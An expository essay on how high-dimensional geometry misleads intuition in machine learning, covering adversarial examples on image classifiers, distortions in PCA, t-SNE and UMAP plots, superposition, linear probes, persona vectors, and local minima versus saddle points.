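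The sum leaves out the original difference between the scores of cats and dogs. If we enlarge every photograph by replacing each pixel with four identical ones, the effect of the aligned changes quadruples, but so does the difference in score between a cat and a dog, and the network is no easier to fool. High dimension alone therefore does not explain adversarial examples. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes a rival proposal, that the boundary passes close to the surface on which the data lie, and calls the question open.

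### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task so simple that the correct answer is known for every input. The inputs are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere a point is on. In two dimensions, the spheres would be circles with an empty ring between them.

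They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new random ones. They then searched for errors using only points on the spheres, so every point they tried truly belonged to its class, and they found some. Random points on the inner sphere were on average 0.18 from the nearest error they found. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In two dimensions, the same kind of network made no errors on the circles after only 100 training examples. The search also found no errors in tests with up to 90 dimensions.

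They also drew the boundary on two-dimensional slices through the centre. On a random slice, the boundary was an almost perfect circle between the two circles of data. On a slice containing one random direction and one direction towards a bad error, the boundary bulged so far that the network confidently assigned some points more than 2 from the centre to the inner sphere. On a slice through two such errors, the network misclassified the entire outer circle. All three drawings were accurate. The misclassified circle is a one-dimensional curve in a 499-dimensional surface, so it adds nothing to the error rate, and a random slice practically never comes near it.

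A simpler network helps to explain how a boundary can be wrong in most directions and still right for nearly every point. Its boundary is an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

where the z's are coordinates along the ellipsoid's axes. The network classifies every point correctly only if each α lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 α's were outside this range, yet Gilmer and colleagues estimated an error rate of about 10⁻²⁰. At a typical point of the inner sphere each z² is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average of all the α's, and the mistakes cancel. Where the i-th axis meets the inner sphere, the sum is αᵢ alone, and if αᵢ is 1.2 the network gets that point wrong.

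With unlimited new training points, the same network got all 500 values right and had no adversarial examples. But when the researchers started a network with settings that produced no errors, training brought errors back within 1,000 steps. This happened because training lowers the average loss, which hardly depends on the rare points the network gets wrong.

### Rare errors are close errors

Gilmer and colleagues proved that any classifier with some errors on the inner sphere has this problem, whatever its design. If p is its accuracy there, then approximately

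average distance to the nearest error ≤ Φ⁻¹(p)/√n

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For an error rate of 1 per cent, it is 2.33. The average distance is then at most about 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.006 in 150,528, on a sphere where two random points are typically 1.41 apart.

Reducing the error rate helps very little. At one error in ten million, Φ⁻¹(p) is 5.2, and the bound in 500 dimensions is 0.23. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100,000 little more than doubles the distance.

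The proof rests on the isoperimetric inequality, which implies that errors covering a given share of the sphere are farthest from everything else when they form a round cap at a pole. On an ordinary globe, a cap covering 1 per cent of the surface begins at 79 degrees of latitude, far from most other points. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, it begins at 6 degrees, and nearly all other points lie just beyond its edge. Errors can therefore be rare and still be close to almost every point, even when they form a single smooth cap with no pockets.

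The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. The average distance to the nearest error was always close to the bound for the network's error rate, so on this task the networks were about as robust as their accuracy allowed.

### When a theorem makes adversarial examples unavoidable

Several groups soon proved similar results for more general data. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) sets out the common pattern. One takes the set of errors and adds every point within a distance ε of it, and concentration of measure then makes the enlarged set cover nearly all the data. The theorems differ in what they assume:

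| Theorem | Data | Classifiers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Spread evenly over two spheres | Any that makes some errors |
| Fawzi and colleagues (2018) | Images that a smooth function produces from Gaussian random numbers | Any |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues (2018) | Any distribution with strong enough concentration of measure | Any that makes some errors |
| Shafahi and colleagues (2018) | Classes on a sphere or in a cube, with a limit on how dense they get | Any, even a perfect one |

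The last of these results comes from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*. They treat an image as a point in a cube whose coordinates run from 0 to 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half the cube, and let U be the greatest density of that class, where an even spread over the whole cube has density 1. With a misprint corrected by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, the theorem reads:

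share of the class that is misclassified or within ε of another label ≥ 1 − U exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

For U = 1 and ε = 1, this share is 99.3 per cent in any number of dimensions. In a photograph with 150,528 values, a change of total length 1 alters each value by about 1/388, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

The theorem covers even perfect classifiers because it counts any nearby input with a different label as an adversarial example, even if that label is correct. If the classes filled the cube evenly, an invisible change could turn a picture of a cat into a real picture of a dog, but photographs aren't like that. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, point out that people recognise images quite robustly, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail for natural images.

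### Real images fill very little of the cube

Gilmer and colleagues had already found evidence that, on MNIST, a given error rate doesn't force errors to be close to the images. They took the direction in which the handwritten digits vary most and made a flat cut that left 1 per cent of the images beyond it. If a network got exactly those images wrong, the average distance from an image to the nearest error would be 6.59. For an ordinary network with 0.7 per cent errors, the average was only 1.3. Another network, trained partly on adversarial examples, made twice as many errors, 1.4 per cent, but its estimated average distance was 5.0.

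Pal and colleagues considered a classifier in n dimensions that is robust to every change of length up to ε on all but a fraction δ of the data. They proved that at least one class must then have all but δ of its probability in a region whose volume is at most exp(−nε) times that of the region the classifier assigns to that class. This is because the robust points lie at least ε inside the classifier's region, which, like a high-dimensional ball, has nearly all its volume near its boundary. For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the factor exp(−nε) is less than 10⁻⁴³.

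Pal and colleagues show that a robust classifier exists if the classes occupy tiny regions that are also well separated. A tiny volume alone isn't enough, since two classes could share it. In their example on the sphere, one class lies within 0.1 of a pole, with its distances from the pole spread evenly over that range. The other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere, so in high dimensions nearly all of it lies near the equator. A flat cut separates the two perfectly, and a change of length 0.01 moves about a tenth of the first class across it and almost none of the second, however many dimensions there are. The inevitability theorem doesn't guarantee adversarial examples here because the first class's density has no upper limit.

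Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated", a term easily confused with concentration of measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prefer "localized", and in June 2026 they published measurements of how localized real images are. They used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures that the network had to attribute to the right image generator. For each class, they fitted a box around the images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary, and computed the λ for which the box's volume is exp(−λn). For the seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels, so the box for a typical class filled about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube. At 96 by 96 pixels, λ rose to 2.91, and it also rose with resolution for the other two collections.

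The rise may be partly an artefact of having too few images. The researchers flipped, rotated and otherwise altered the originals to produce at least 30,000 images per class, but two of the collections started with only a few hundred per class. At the lowest resolution this gives about ten images per dimension, but at the highest it gives barely one, and a box fitted to so few points comes out too thin. Even at the lowest resolution, though, where λ = 0.80, the theorem guarantees nothing until the mean squared change per value reaches about 0.25, equivalent to changing every value by half the full brightness range. The changes that fool networks in practice have mean squares between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶, too small for the theorem to cover.

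### More pixels, easier to fool

Although the theorems don't apply, networks become easier to fool as images get larger. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank each image to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, keeping the content the same. They trained 192 networks, combining four architectures with ordinary training and three kinds of defence, and measured the mean squared change needed to fool each network on 90 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each size, the change needed fell about sixfold from the smallest food photographs to the largest, and more than twentyfold for AI-generated pictures, even though networks generally classified unaltered images better at higher resolution.

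Two simple cases help to interpret these figures. In the first, Shafahi and colleagues made a "big MNIST" by replacing every pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that the best achievable robustness, measured as mean squared change per pixel, is the same at every image size. In the second, data are spread evenly over the cube, and the total length of the necessary change stays fixed as dimensions are added. The mean squared change per pixel would then fall in inverse proportion to the number of pixels, or 39-fold over this range. Results for real networks on real photographs fall between these two cases.

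It is unclear how much of this comes from the images and how much from the networks. Ordinary networks became more vulnerable on big MNIST, even though the theorem shows that this was avoidable, and Shafahi and colleagues attribute it to weak training. They also found that networks were far easier to fool on CIFAR-10 than on big MNIST, although the images have nearly the same number of dimensions (3,072 and 3,136). They attribute this difference to the greater variety of images within each CIFAR-10 class. They consider the question in their title ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, how the size of a change is measured and how strong the attacker is. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks' architecture is mainly responsible.

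The same study also shows that the drawing is misleading for more than two classes. In the experiments, forcing a particular wrong answer took on average only about two to four times the mean squared change needed for any wrong answer, which makes the change 1.5 to 2 times as long. No two classes were too far apart for this to be practical. In the drawing, some regions share no border, so getting from one to another means crossing a third.

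### Directions that lead off the data

A common explanation of adversarial examples assumes that natural images lie on or near a thin, curved surface. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, emphasise the surface's codimension, the number of dimensions of the space minus that of the surface. Training covers only the surface, but a robust network must also classify every point within ε of it correctly, and that region extends in every dimension of the space.

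In one experiment, researchers placed two circles, of radius 1 and 3, in spaces of increasing dimension and trained networks on 1,000 points from each. The circles stayed the same, but the networks became easier to fool with altered inputs as the dimension of the surrounding space grew. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, labelled the same altered inputs almost perfectly. Extra dimensions therefore make errors possible, but whether errors occur depends on how the classifier labels points away from the training data.

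Drawings also mislead about how much of the space near a surface is covered by balls around points on it. On paper, discs centred on evenly spaced dots along a line, and just large enough to cover the line, also cover most of the band around it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that in high dimensions such balls can cover very little of the surrounding region. For a flat two-dimensional sheet in d dimensions, covered by balls centred on a regular grid, their bound works out at a share of at most π/d of the region within one ball radius of the sheet, or 0.6 per cent in 500 dimensions. Training a network to be right in a ball around each example therefore need not make it right everywhere near the surface. In their tests on two such sheets, networks trained this way still failed within the distance for which they had been trained, and failed more easily as the codimension rose.

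The evidence on the direction of the adversarial changes is weaker than it looks. For circles in the plane, 88 per cent of the changes were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle, against 11 per cent of random directions. With codimension 500, 93 per cent of the changes were that close to perpendicular, but so were more than 99.9 per cent of random directions. The changes therefore showed no preference for leaving the surface, though someone used to three dimensions would see a strong one.

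### The dimpled sheet

Shamir and colleagues replace the usual drawing with one in three dimensions. The images lie on a flat horizontal sheet inside a box, with red and blue clusters mixed across it. In their simulation, the boundary lay almost flat along the sheet, with shallow dimples that took it just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones. It first settled along the sheet and then developed the dimples. The usual drawing would instead suggest vertical walls between the clusters. In this picture, every image is close to the boundary in the vertical direction, which leads away from all other images. Beyond the boundary is a vast region of inputs that the network assigns to another class, such as guacamole, although they look nothing like it.

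For real photographs the support is less direct. When Shamir and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then stopped falling, as expected if training has two phases. But the distance was small from the start, which they attribute to the high dimension. They also compared changes along an approximate image surface with changes perpendicular to it. Changes along the surface made visual sense, such as opening the loops of an 8 to make a 2, but had to be much larger to cross the boundary. Some of that difference is expected. If the surface has between a hundredth and a tenth of the dimensions of the full image space, and the network's gradient is spread evenly over all directions, a step along the surface must be 3 to 10 times longer than a perpendicular step to have the same effect.

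Other evidence counts against the claim that adversarial examples always lie off the data surface. The errors on the two spheres lay on that surface by construction. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that altered images close to the surface of natural images, which was approximated in two ways, fooled networks more often than altered images that left it. All such studies are limited because nobody knows exactly where the surface of natural images is. A video review with the same title as the paper, *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, also disputes the model and proposes a "stretchy feature model" instead. The new drawing still has only one direction that leads off the sheet, whereas real photographs have thousands.

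A newer account concerns the size of the region across the boundary. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class and found that it has orders of magnitude more dimensions than the corresponding human concept. For CIFAR-10, the set had about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while the natural images in a class have about 20. If the set were flat and an image pointed in a random direction relative to it, the distance from the image to the set would be about √(12/3,072), or 6 per cent, of the image's length. For a flat set with 20 dimensions, it would be over 99 per cent. For ImageNet photographs, where the set has about 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, it would be 32 per cent. Far smaller changes fool networks on such photographs, so either a flat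 set is too crude a model or the number of dimensions is only part of the explanation.

### Changes that carry information

All these accounts treat adversarial examples as mistakes in places where the data give no guidance. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples come from something the network has learned correctly. Images contain patterns that predict the class, but people don't notice these patterns and a small change can reverse them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes these "non-robust features" as highly predictive but brittle.

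In a two-class version of their main experiment, they first trained a network to tell cats from guacamole. They then altered each photograph slightly so that the network labelled cats as guacamole and guacamole as cats. They trained a new network on only the altered photographs, using these wrong labels, so every picture that looked like a cat to a person was labelled "guacamole". The new network still recognised cats in unaltered photographs with good accuracy. If the alterations had been meaningless noise that happened to change the first network's output, the second network could not have learned anything about real cats from them.

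Shamir and colleagues explain the result with their dimpled sheet. The altered cats lie slightly below the original sheet and the altered guacamole slightly above it. A boundary that stays close to this shifted sheet and then bends to fit the wrong labels ends up almost where the first network's boundary was. Shamir and colleagues think the two explanations may be complementary, with the non-robust features corresponding to directions off the sheet.

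The two accounts differ more on transfer. An image altered to fool one network often fools others too, and they often give the same wrong answer. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares networks to hastily written programs and remarks that different programs would be unlikely to share a bug. If networks trained on similar data learn the same predictive patterns, we would expect them to share errors. Shamir and colleagues list transfer as the main problem their model leaves open, and hope that the common shape of the image surface will help explain it.

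Ilyas and colleagues later restated their claim in *Discussion and Author Responses*, saying that vulnerability "can arise" from useful features. This wording allows for other causes, such as the one in the case of the two spheres, where an error rate too small to measure was enough to put an error near almost every point.

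## Flattened maps of what a network represents

A layer of a language model turns each token into a vector of thousands of numbers. To find out what these vectors represent, researchers record them for many inputs and flatten them into a two-dimensional plot. They may see clusters, a circle, or a clean gap between true and false statements, and conclude that the model organises information in that shape. Some of these conclusions have held up. But common flattening methods can also produce clusters and waves from data that have neither, and in thousands of dimensions a clean gap between two groups means little unless there are very many examples.

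### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average vector from every point. It then finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction perpendicular to the first along which they vary most, and so on. A PCA plot shows each point's position along the first two directions.

A PCA plot is a projection, so it can shrink distances but not stretch them. If the first two components account for 15 per cent of the variance and the rest is unrelated to them, two points that coincide on the plot are typically still 92 per cent as far apart in the full space as two points picked at random.

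In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) show that a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several Gaussians, and the outline of a dinosaur can all have identical principal components. PCA captures all the structure in the single cloud but not in the other two. Their paper comments on Shinn (2023), which showed that PCA can extract oscillations from smooth signals that don't oscillate.

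*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a short derivation of such an artefact. Suppose many neurons respond with the same bump-shaped signal z(t), but neuron i with a small time shift τᵢ. Then

z(t + τᵢ) ≈ z(t) + τᵢ z′(t)

The first component is the bump. The second is its slope z′, which is positive while the bump rises and negative while it falls, so it looks like one cycle of a wave. If we plot the two components against each other, they form a closed loop, as if the neurons' activity had rotated, although each neuron only rose and fell once.

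Noise can produce tidy curves as well. The LessWrong post *the purposeful drunkard* considers plots that follow activations from layer to layer. If every layer added a random update, the activations would take a random walk with no pattern to find. Yet the first two principal components of a long random walk in many dimensions trace a parabola. Readers can also mistake noise for structure in plots of a network's path through parameter space during training.

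### t-SNE and UMAP

PCA often blurs small groups together. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) compares several methods on 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into vectors. PCA produced a fuzzy cloud, while t-SNE and UMAP showed many clusters that matched topics such as video games or mathematics.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out how t-SNE works. It first scores how similar each point j is to point i, using the distance d between them:

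similarity of j to i = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ/2σᵢ²) / (sum of exp(−d²ᵢₖ/2σᵢ²) over all other points k)

The method chooses the width σᵢ separately for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. It then averages the two scores for each pair and places the points in the plane, where similarity is proportional to 1/(1 + distance²). Gradient descent moves the points to make these similarities match the averaged scores as closely as possible. UMAP is similar. According to *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease*, it links each point to its nearest neighbours, weights the links, and looks for a layout in the plane whose links match them.

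Adding a constant C to every squared distance does not change t-SNE's similarity formula, because the factor exp(−C/2σᵢ²) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Take two clusters whose points are 1 apart within a cluster and 10 apart across clusters, so the squared distances are 1 and 100. If we add 10,000 to both, the distances become 100.0 and 100.5. The clusters have almost disappeared, but t-SNE draws the same picture. Bergam and colleagues prove that any clustered t-SNE plot could have come from data with arbitrarily weak clusters. They built a weakly clustered version of a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and its plot was practically indistinguishable from the original. They also produced strikingly different plots from 200 equidistant points by changing the squared distances by at most 1 per cent. Finally, they prove that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely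 far from all the others, even if it is.

Independent noise in thousands of coordinates adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. Adding a constant to all the squared distances doesn't affect t-SNE, so it can often find groups that the noise has almost hidden. But the plot won't show how much noise there was.

### An elephant made of cells

The best-known dispute about these plots is in biology, where researchers describe a cell by the activity of thousands of genes. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, listed each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after flattening. The average dissimilarity between the lists, where 1 means no overlap, was consistently above 0.7, which corresponds to fewer than 14 shared neighbours. They also examined small groups in which every cell was equally far from every other. Tightly packed groups and widely spaced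 ones looked the same in the UMAP plot.

Chari and Pachter write that keeping the distances among 10,000 cells accurate to within 20 per cent would take at least 1,842 dimensions. But that figure, 8 ln(10,000)/0.2², is the number that the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees is enough for any 10,000 points, and some data need far fewer. Two dimensions can still be far too few. If 10,000 points are all equally far apart, any flat drawing must put the farthest pair at least 99 times as far apart as the closest, because fitting that many points without crowding them takes a wide area. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) similarly proves that, in many cases, no fixed number of dimensions can preserve neighbourhoods as the dataset grows.

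To show how arbitrary the plots are, Chari and Pachter trained a network to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant. On two measures of fidelity, the elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve. They could identify a cell's type from its nearest neighbours on the plot for more than 90 per cent of cells with t-SNE and UMAP, but for less than 62 per cent with the elephant or PCA. All the plots lost most of the cells' original nearest neighbours, but t-SNE and UMAP kept between 15 and 40 per cent of them, compared with under 5 per cent for the elephant and PCA. Since the cell types came from clustering, Lause and colleagues repeated the comparison on simulated cells with known types and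 reached the same conclusion.

Lause and colleagues refute the elephant example but accept the measured distortions. Points that are close together on a t-SNE or UMAP plot are usually of the same kind, but the sizes of clusters and the gaps between them are unreliable. Both sides advise against using the plots for quantitative analysis. Lause and colleagues recommend using them to generate hypotheses to test in the full space, while Chari and Pachter consider them counterproductive even for that.

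### More features than dimensions

If each concept, or feature, has a direction of its own, a two-dimensional drawing suggests that a layer has room for only as many features as it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this with a small network that squeezes a list of features x through a narrow layer h and tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

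ReLU replaces negative values with zero, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and each column of W is the direction of one feature. In one experiment, the network had five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When all features were always present, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

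Feature directions arranged in a pentagon overlap a great deal. If one feature is present with value 1, the two features next to it have readings of 0.31 and the other two have readings of −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings, and an offset of −0.31 removes the two readings of 0.31. But if two features that aren't next to each other are present at once, each has a reading of only 0.19 before the offset, while the absent feature between them has a reading of 0.62. The pentagon is useful only because such combinations are rare. When each feature is absent 90 per cent of the time, two or more are present in 8 per cent of inputs.

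In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of 0.016, so one feature barely disturbs the reading of another. The disturbances have random signs, so k features together disturb a reading by about √(k/4,096). It therefore takes about 400 features to disturb a reading as much as one neighbour does in the pentagon. Anyone who generalises from the pentagon will overestimate the interference and underestimate how many features can share a layer.

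A layer this wide has room for many features, but a trained network does not necessarily arrange them at random. In a toy network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found features arranged in small groups, such as pairs, triangles and tetrahedra, in which each feature interferes with only a few others. They suspect that this geometry is at least partly peculiar to the toy model. The toy model's features also occur independently of one another, unlike features in real text.

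### A plane through any 2,000 examples

A linear probe that perfectly separates the true and false statements it was trained on doesn't by itself show that the network represents truth as a direction. Suppose a researcher records 2,000 activation vectors from a 4,096-dimensional layer, half for true statements and half for false ones. The researcher then trains a linear probe, which looks for a direction w and an offset b such that w·x + b is positive when the activation vector x comes from a true statement and negative when it comes from a false one. The probe classifies every example correctly, and a plot along w shows two groups with a wide gap. If the 2,000 vectors are linearly independent, a probe could separate them just as well with randomly assigned labels.

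The gap would be there even if the researcher had assigned the labels by tossing a coin. As in linear regression with more coordinates than examples, the probe can fit any labels exactly, provided the points are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignments such as three on one line. In n dimensions, this works for up to n + 1 points. For larger numbers, Thomas Cover's theorem of 1965 counts the labellings of N points that a plane can separate:

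2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, n)]

where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N − 1, and there are 2^N labellings in all.

| Dimensions | Points | Share of labellings that a plane (or line) can separate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 100% |
| 2 | 20 | 0.04% |
| 4,096 | 2,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 8,194 | 50% |
| 4,096 | 9,000 | about 10^−17 |

If a line separates 20 dots on a page by label, that is good evidence that the labels are related to the dots' positions. People draw the same conclusion in activation space, which has so many dimensions that a plane can separate 2,000 points by label even when the labels are unrelated to the positions.

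### What rescues the inference

Testing a probe on new examples removes this particular illusion. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, the probe will get about half the new examples right, however well it separated the training examples. High accuracy on held-out data therefore shows that the activations contain something that predicts the label.

That something may not be the concept. A probe for parts of speech could do well on new sentences by recognising individual words and remembering their usual label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving every word a random label that it keeps wherever it appears. They define

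selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In tests of part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural-network probes with similar accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes.

Results on control tasks need interpretation too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" is always a noun or always a verb in such a task, which makes the task unlike language and rewards memorising. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probing method scored 74 per cent on a control task, only 20 points below its score on the real task. This small gap made it look like the least selective method, although other tests showed the opposite. The gap was misleading because the activations contained each word's identity,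 and therefore its supposedly random label.

A control works better when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would help the model when patched into a direct answer. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe might have learned only to detect position. To test this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

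Even a selective probe shows only that the activations contain the information. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers add a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations and check whether the output changes as expected. They often compare the result with the effect of a random direction of the same length, but this is a weak test. Short random steps in thousands of dimensions hardly change the output, so many directions will have a larger effect without representing the concept. Comparing the result with the effect of a direction that has a different known meaning is a stricter test.

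### Maps of a model's character

Two recent lines of work describe a language model's character by its position along a few directions. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), each vector is the average activation when the model shows a trait minus the average when it doesn't, and the procedure can start from a plain-language description of the trait.

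A plot of the original examples along such a vector would be weak evidence, because groups can look separated even when their labels are random. If m examples per group are drawn from the same distribution, the gap between the groups along the difference of their averages is about √(2R/m) standard deviations, where R is the effective number of directions in which the activations vary. With 100 examples per group, the gap is 9 standard deviations if the activations vary evenly over 4,096 dimensions, and 1.4 if they vary mostly in 100 directions.

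The case for persona vectors doesn't depend on such a plot. Adding a persona vector strengthens the trait in the model's output, and subtracting it suppresses the trait, which can counter unwanted changes from later training. Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to monitor a model's character during use and to predict how training would shift it. Later researchers made ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five personality dimension, and found that they could combine them with simple arithmetic.

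*The Assistant Axis* (2026) makes the bolder claim that a single direction captures how far a model is from its default persona as a helpful assistant. The researchers recorded activations for many characters and found this direction as the leading principal component. PCA always returns a leading component, so finding one proves little, but the researchers also intervened on the direction. Steering activations away from the assistant end made models more inclined to identify as someone or something else, and keeping activations within a fixed range along the axis made behaviour more stable. Models also drifted away from the assistant end in some ordinary conversations, without anyone intending it.

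These experiments support using the axis to detect and reduce one kind of change, but not treating it as a complete map of character. Two internal states at the same point on the axis can differ in thousands of other directions, so a reading near the assistant end cannot rule out a change in one of those directions.

### Circles, and what lies between the points

Some features take more than one direction to represent. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched two language models automatically for such features and found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles. They report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to compute, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

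The circles may come from the statistics of language. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found that how often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them. They prove that this symmetry puts the months on a circle in simple models of word vectors. The circle remained when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and derives a sphere for the positions of celestial objects. Such a circle is present in the activations, but it would appear whether or not the model computed anything with it.

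A drawn circle also suggests that the points between Monday and Tuesday mean something, such as Monday evening. Engels and colleagues found that the model's circles represent time as continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a closed curve through the average activations for the seven days and, in an early layer, moved the activations along it at constant speed. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. When they did the same in a late layer, the output changed more smoothly, which may explain why earlier researchers took the curve to be continuous.

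Phrases about the time of day moved the activations along the curve by at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" moved them about as far. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally long step off the curve, in the direction that distinguishes late from early, changed it by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day in a direction almost at right angles to the circle.

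In ordinary text, activations for the same day were so widely scattered that they at first seemed to fill the gaps. Gupta and colleagues then swapped the day in each excerpt for each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions' activations. The scatter shrank from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, leaving seven separate clusters. Most of the scatter had come from the surrounding text, which shifts all seven days together. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle. They note that the days of the week are themselves discrete, so the result may not apply to continuous quantities.

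The number of characters in a line of text comes closer to such a quantity. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model represents the running count as a position on a curve that winds through a few dimensions, and parts of the network "twist" this curve to compare the count with the line width. They tested this mechanism by altering the activations. They also found character sequences that disrupt the model's count, much as an optical illusion distorts a person's judgement of length. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* later found features tuned to particular positions in openly available models.

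## Local minima, saddle points and the ball rolling downhill

Introductions to neural networks often draw the loss as a wavy line with a ball on it. The ball rolls into the first dip and stays there, even if a much deeper dip lies beyond the next hump. The dip is a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change can improve. If loss landscapes looked like this, training would usually produce a poor network. In a 2015 review, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton recalled that many researchers expected this in the late 1990s, and that most of the field had given up on neural networks. In practice, poor local minima cause little trouble when training large networks. The usual explanation is that most of the dips become saddle points in high dimensions. This explanation is partly right, and biologists had argued about the same idea some eighty years earlier.

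### Fitness peaks

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as a climb through a landscape whose height is fitness. *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (Krug and Oros, 2023) quotes his worry that selection would carry a species to the nearest peak, while "innumerable other peaks" stood higher on the far side of valleys. Ronald Fisher had already objected in a 1931 letter. He speculated that true peaks should be very rare, because a peak has to curve downwards in every dimension and most stationary points in a high-dimensional space are therefore saddles. In a reply quoted in Plutynski's *The Rise and Fall of the Adaptive Landscape?*, Wright conceded that a continuously upward path between two points becomes more likely as dimensions are added. In print, the two mainly fought over Wright's claim that major evolutionary change requires random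 drift in small populations, which *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (Frank, 2011) identifies as the focus of Fisher's criticism.

Pahujani and Krug (2025), in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, show with a simple model that both were partly right. Suppose a genotype has L sites with two variants each, and every genotype gets a random fitness, independent of all the others. Each genotype has L neighbours, which differ from it at one site, and it is a peak if it is the fittest of these L + 1. Therefore

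chance that a genotype is a peak = 1/(L + 1)

expected number of peaks = 2^L/(L + 1)

With 100 sites, fewer than one genotype in a hundred is a peak, as Fisher expected, but there are more than 10²⁸ peaks, as Wright expected.

The chance is 1 in 101 rather than 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ because the comparisons with the 100 neighbours are not independent. A genotype of median fitness beats all its neighbours with probability 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. A genotype fitter than 99 per cent of all others does so with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. Peaks are therefore common among the fittest genotypes and almost absent elsewhere.

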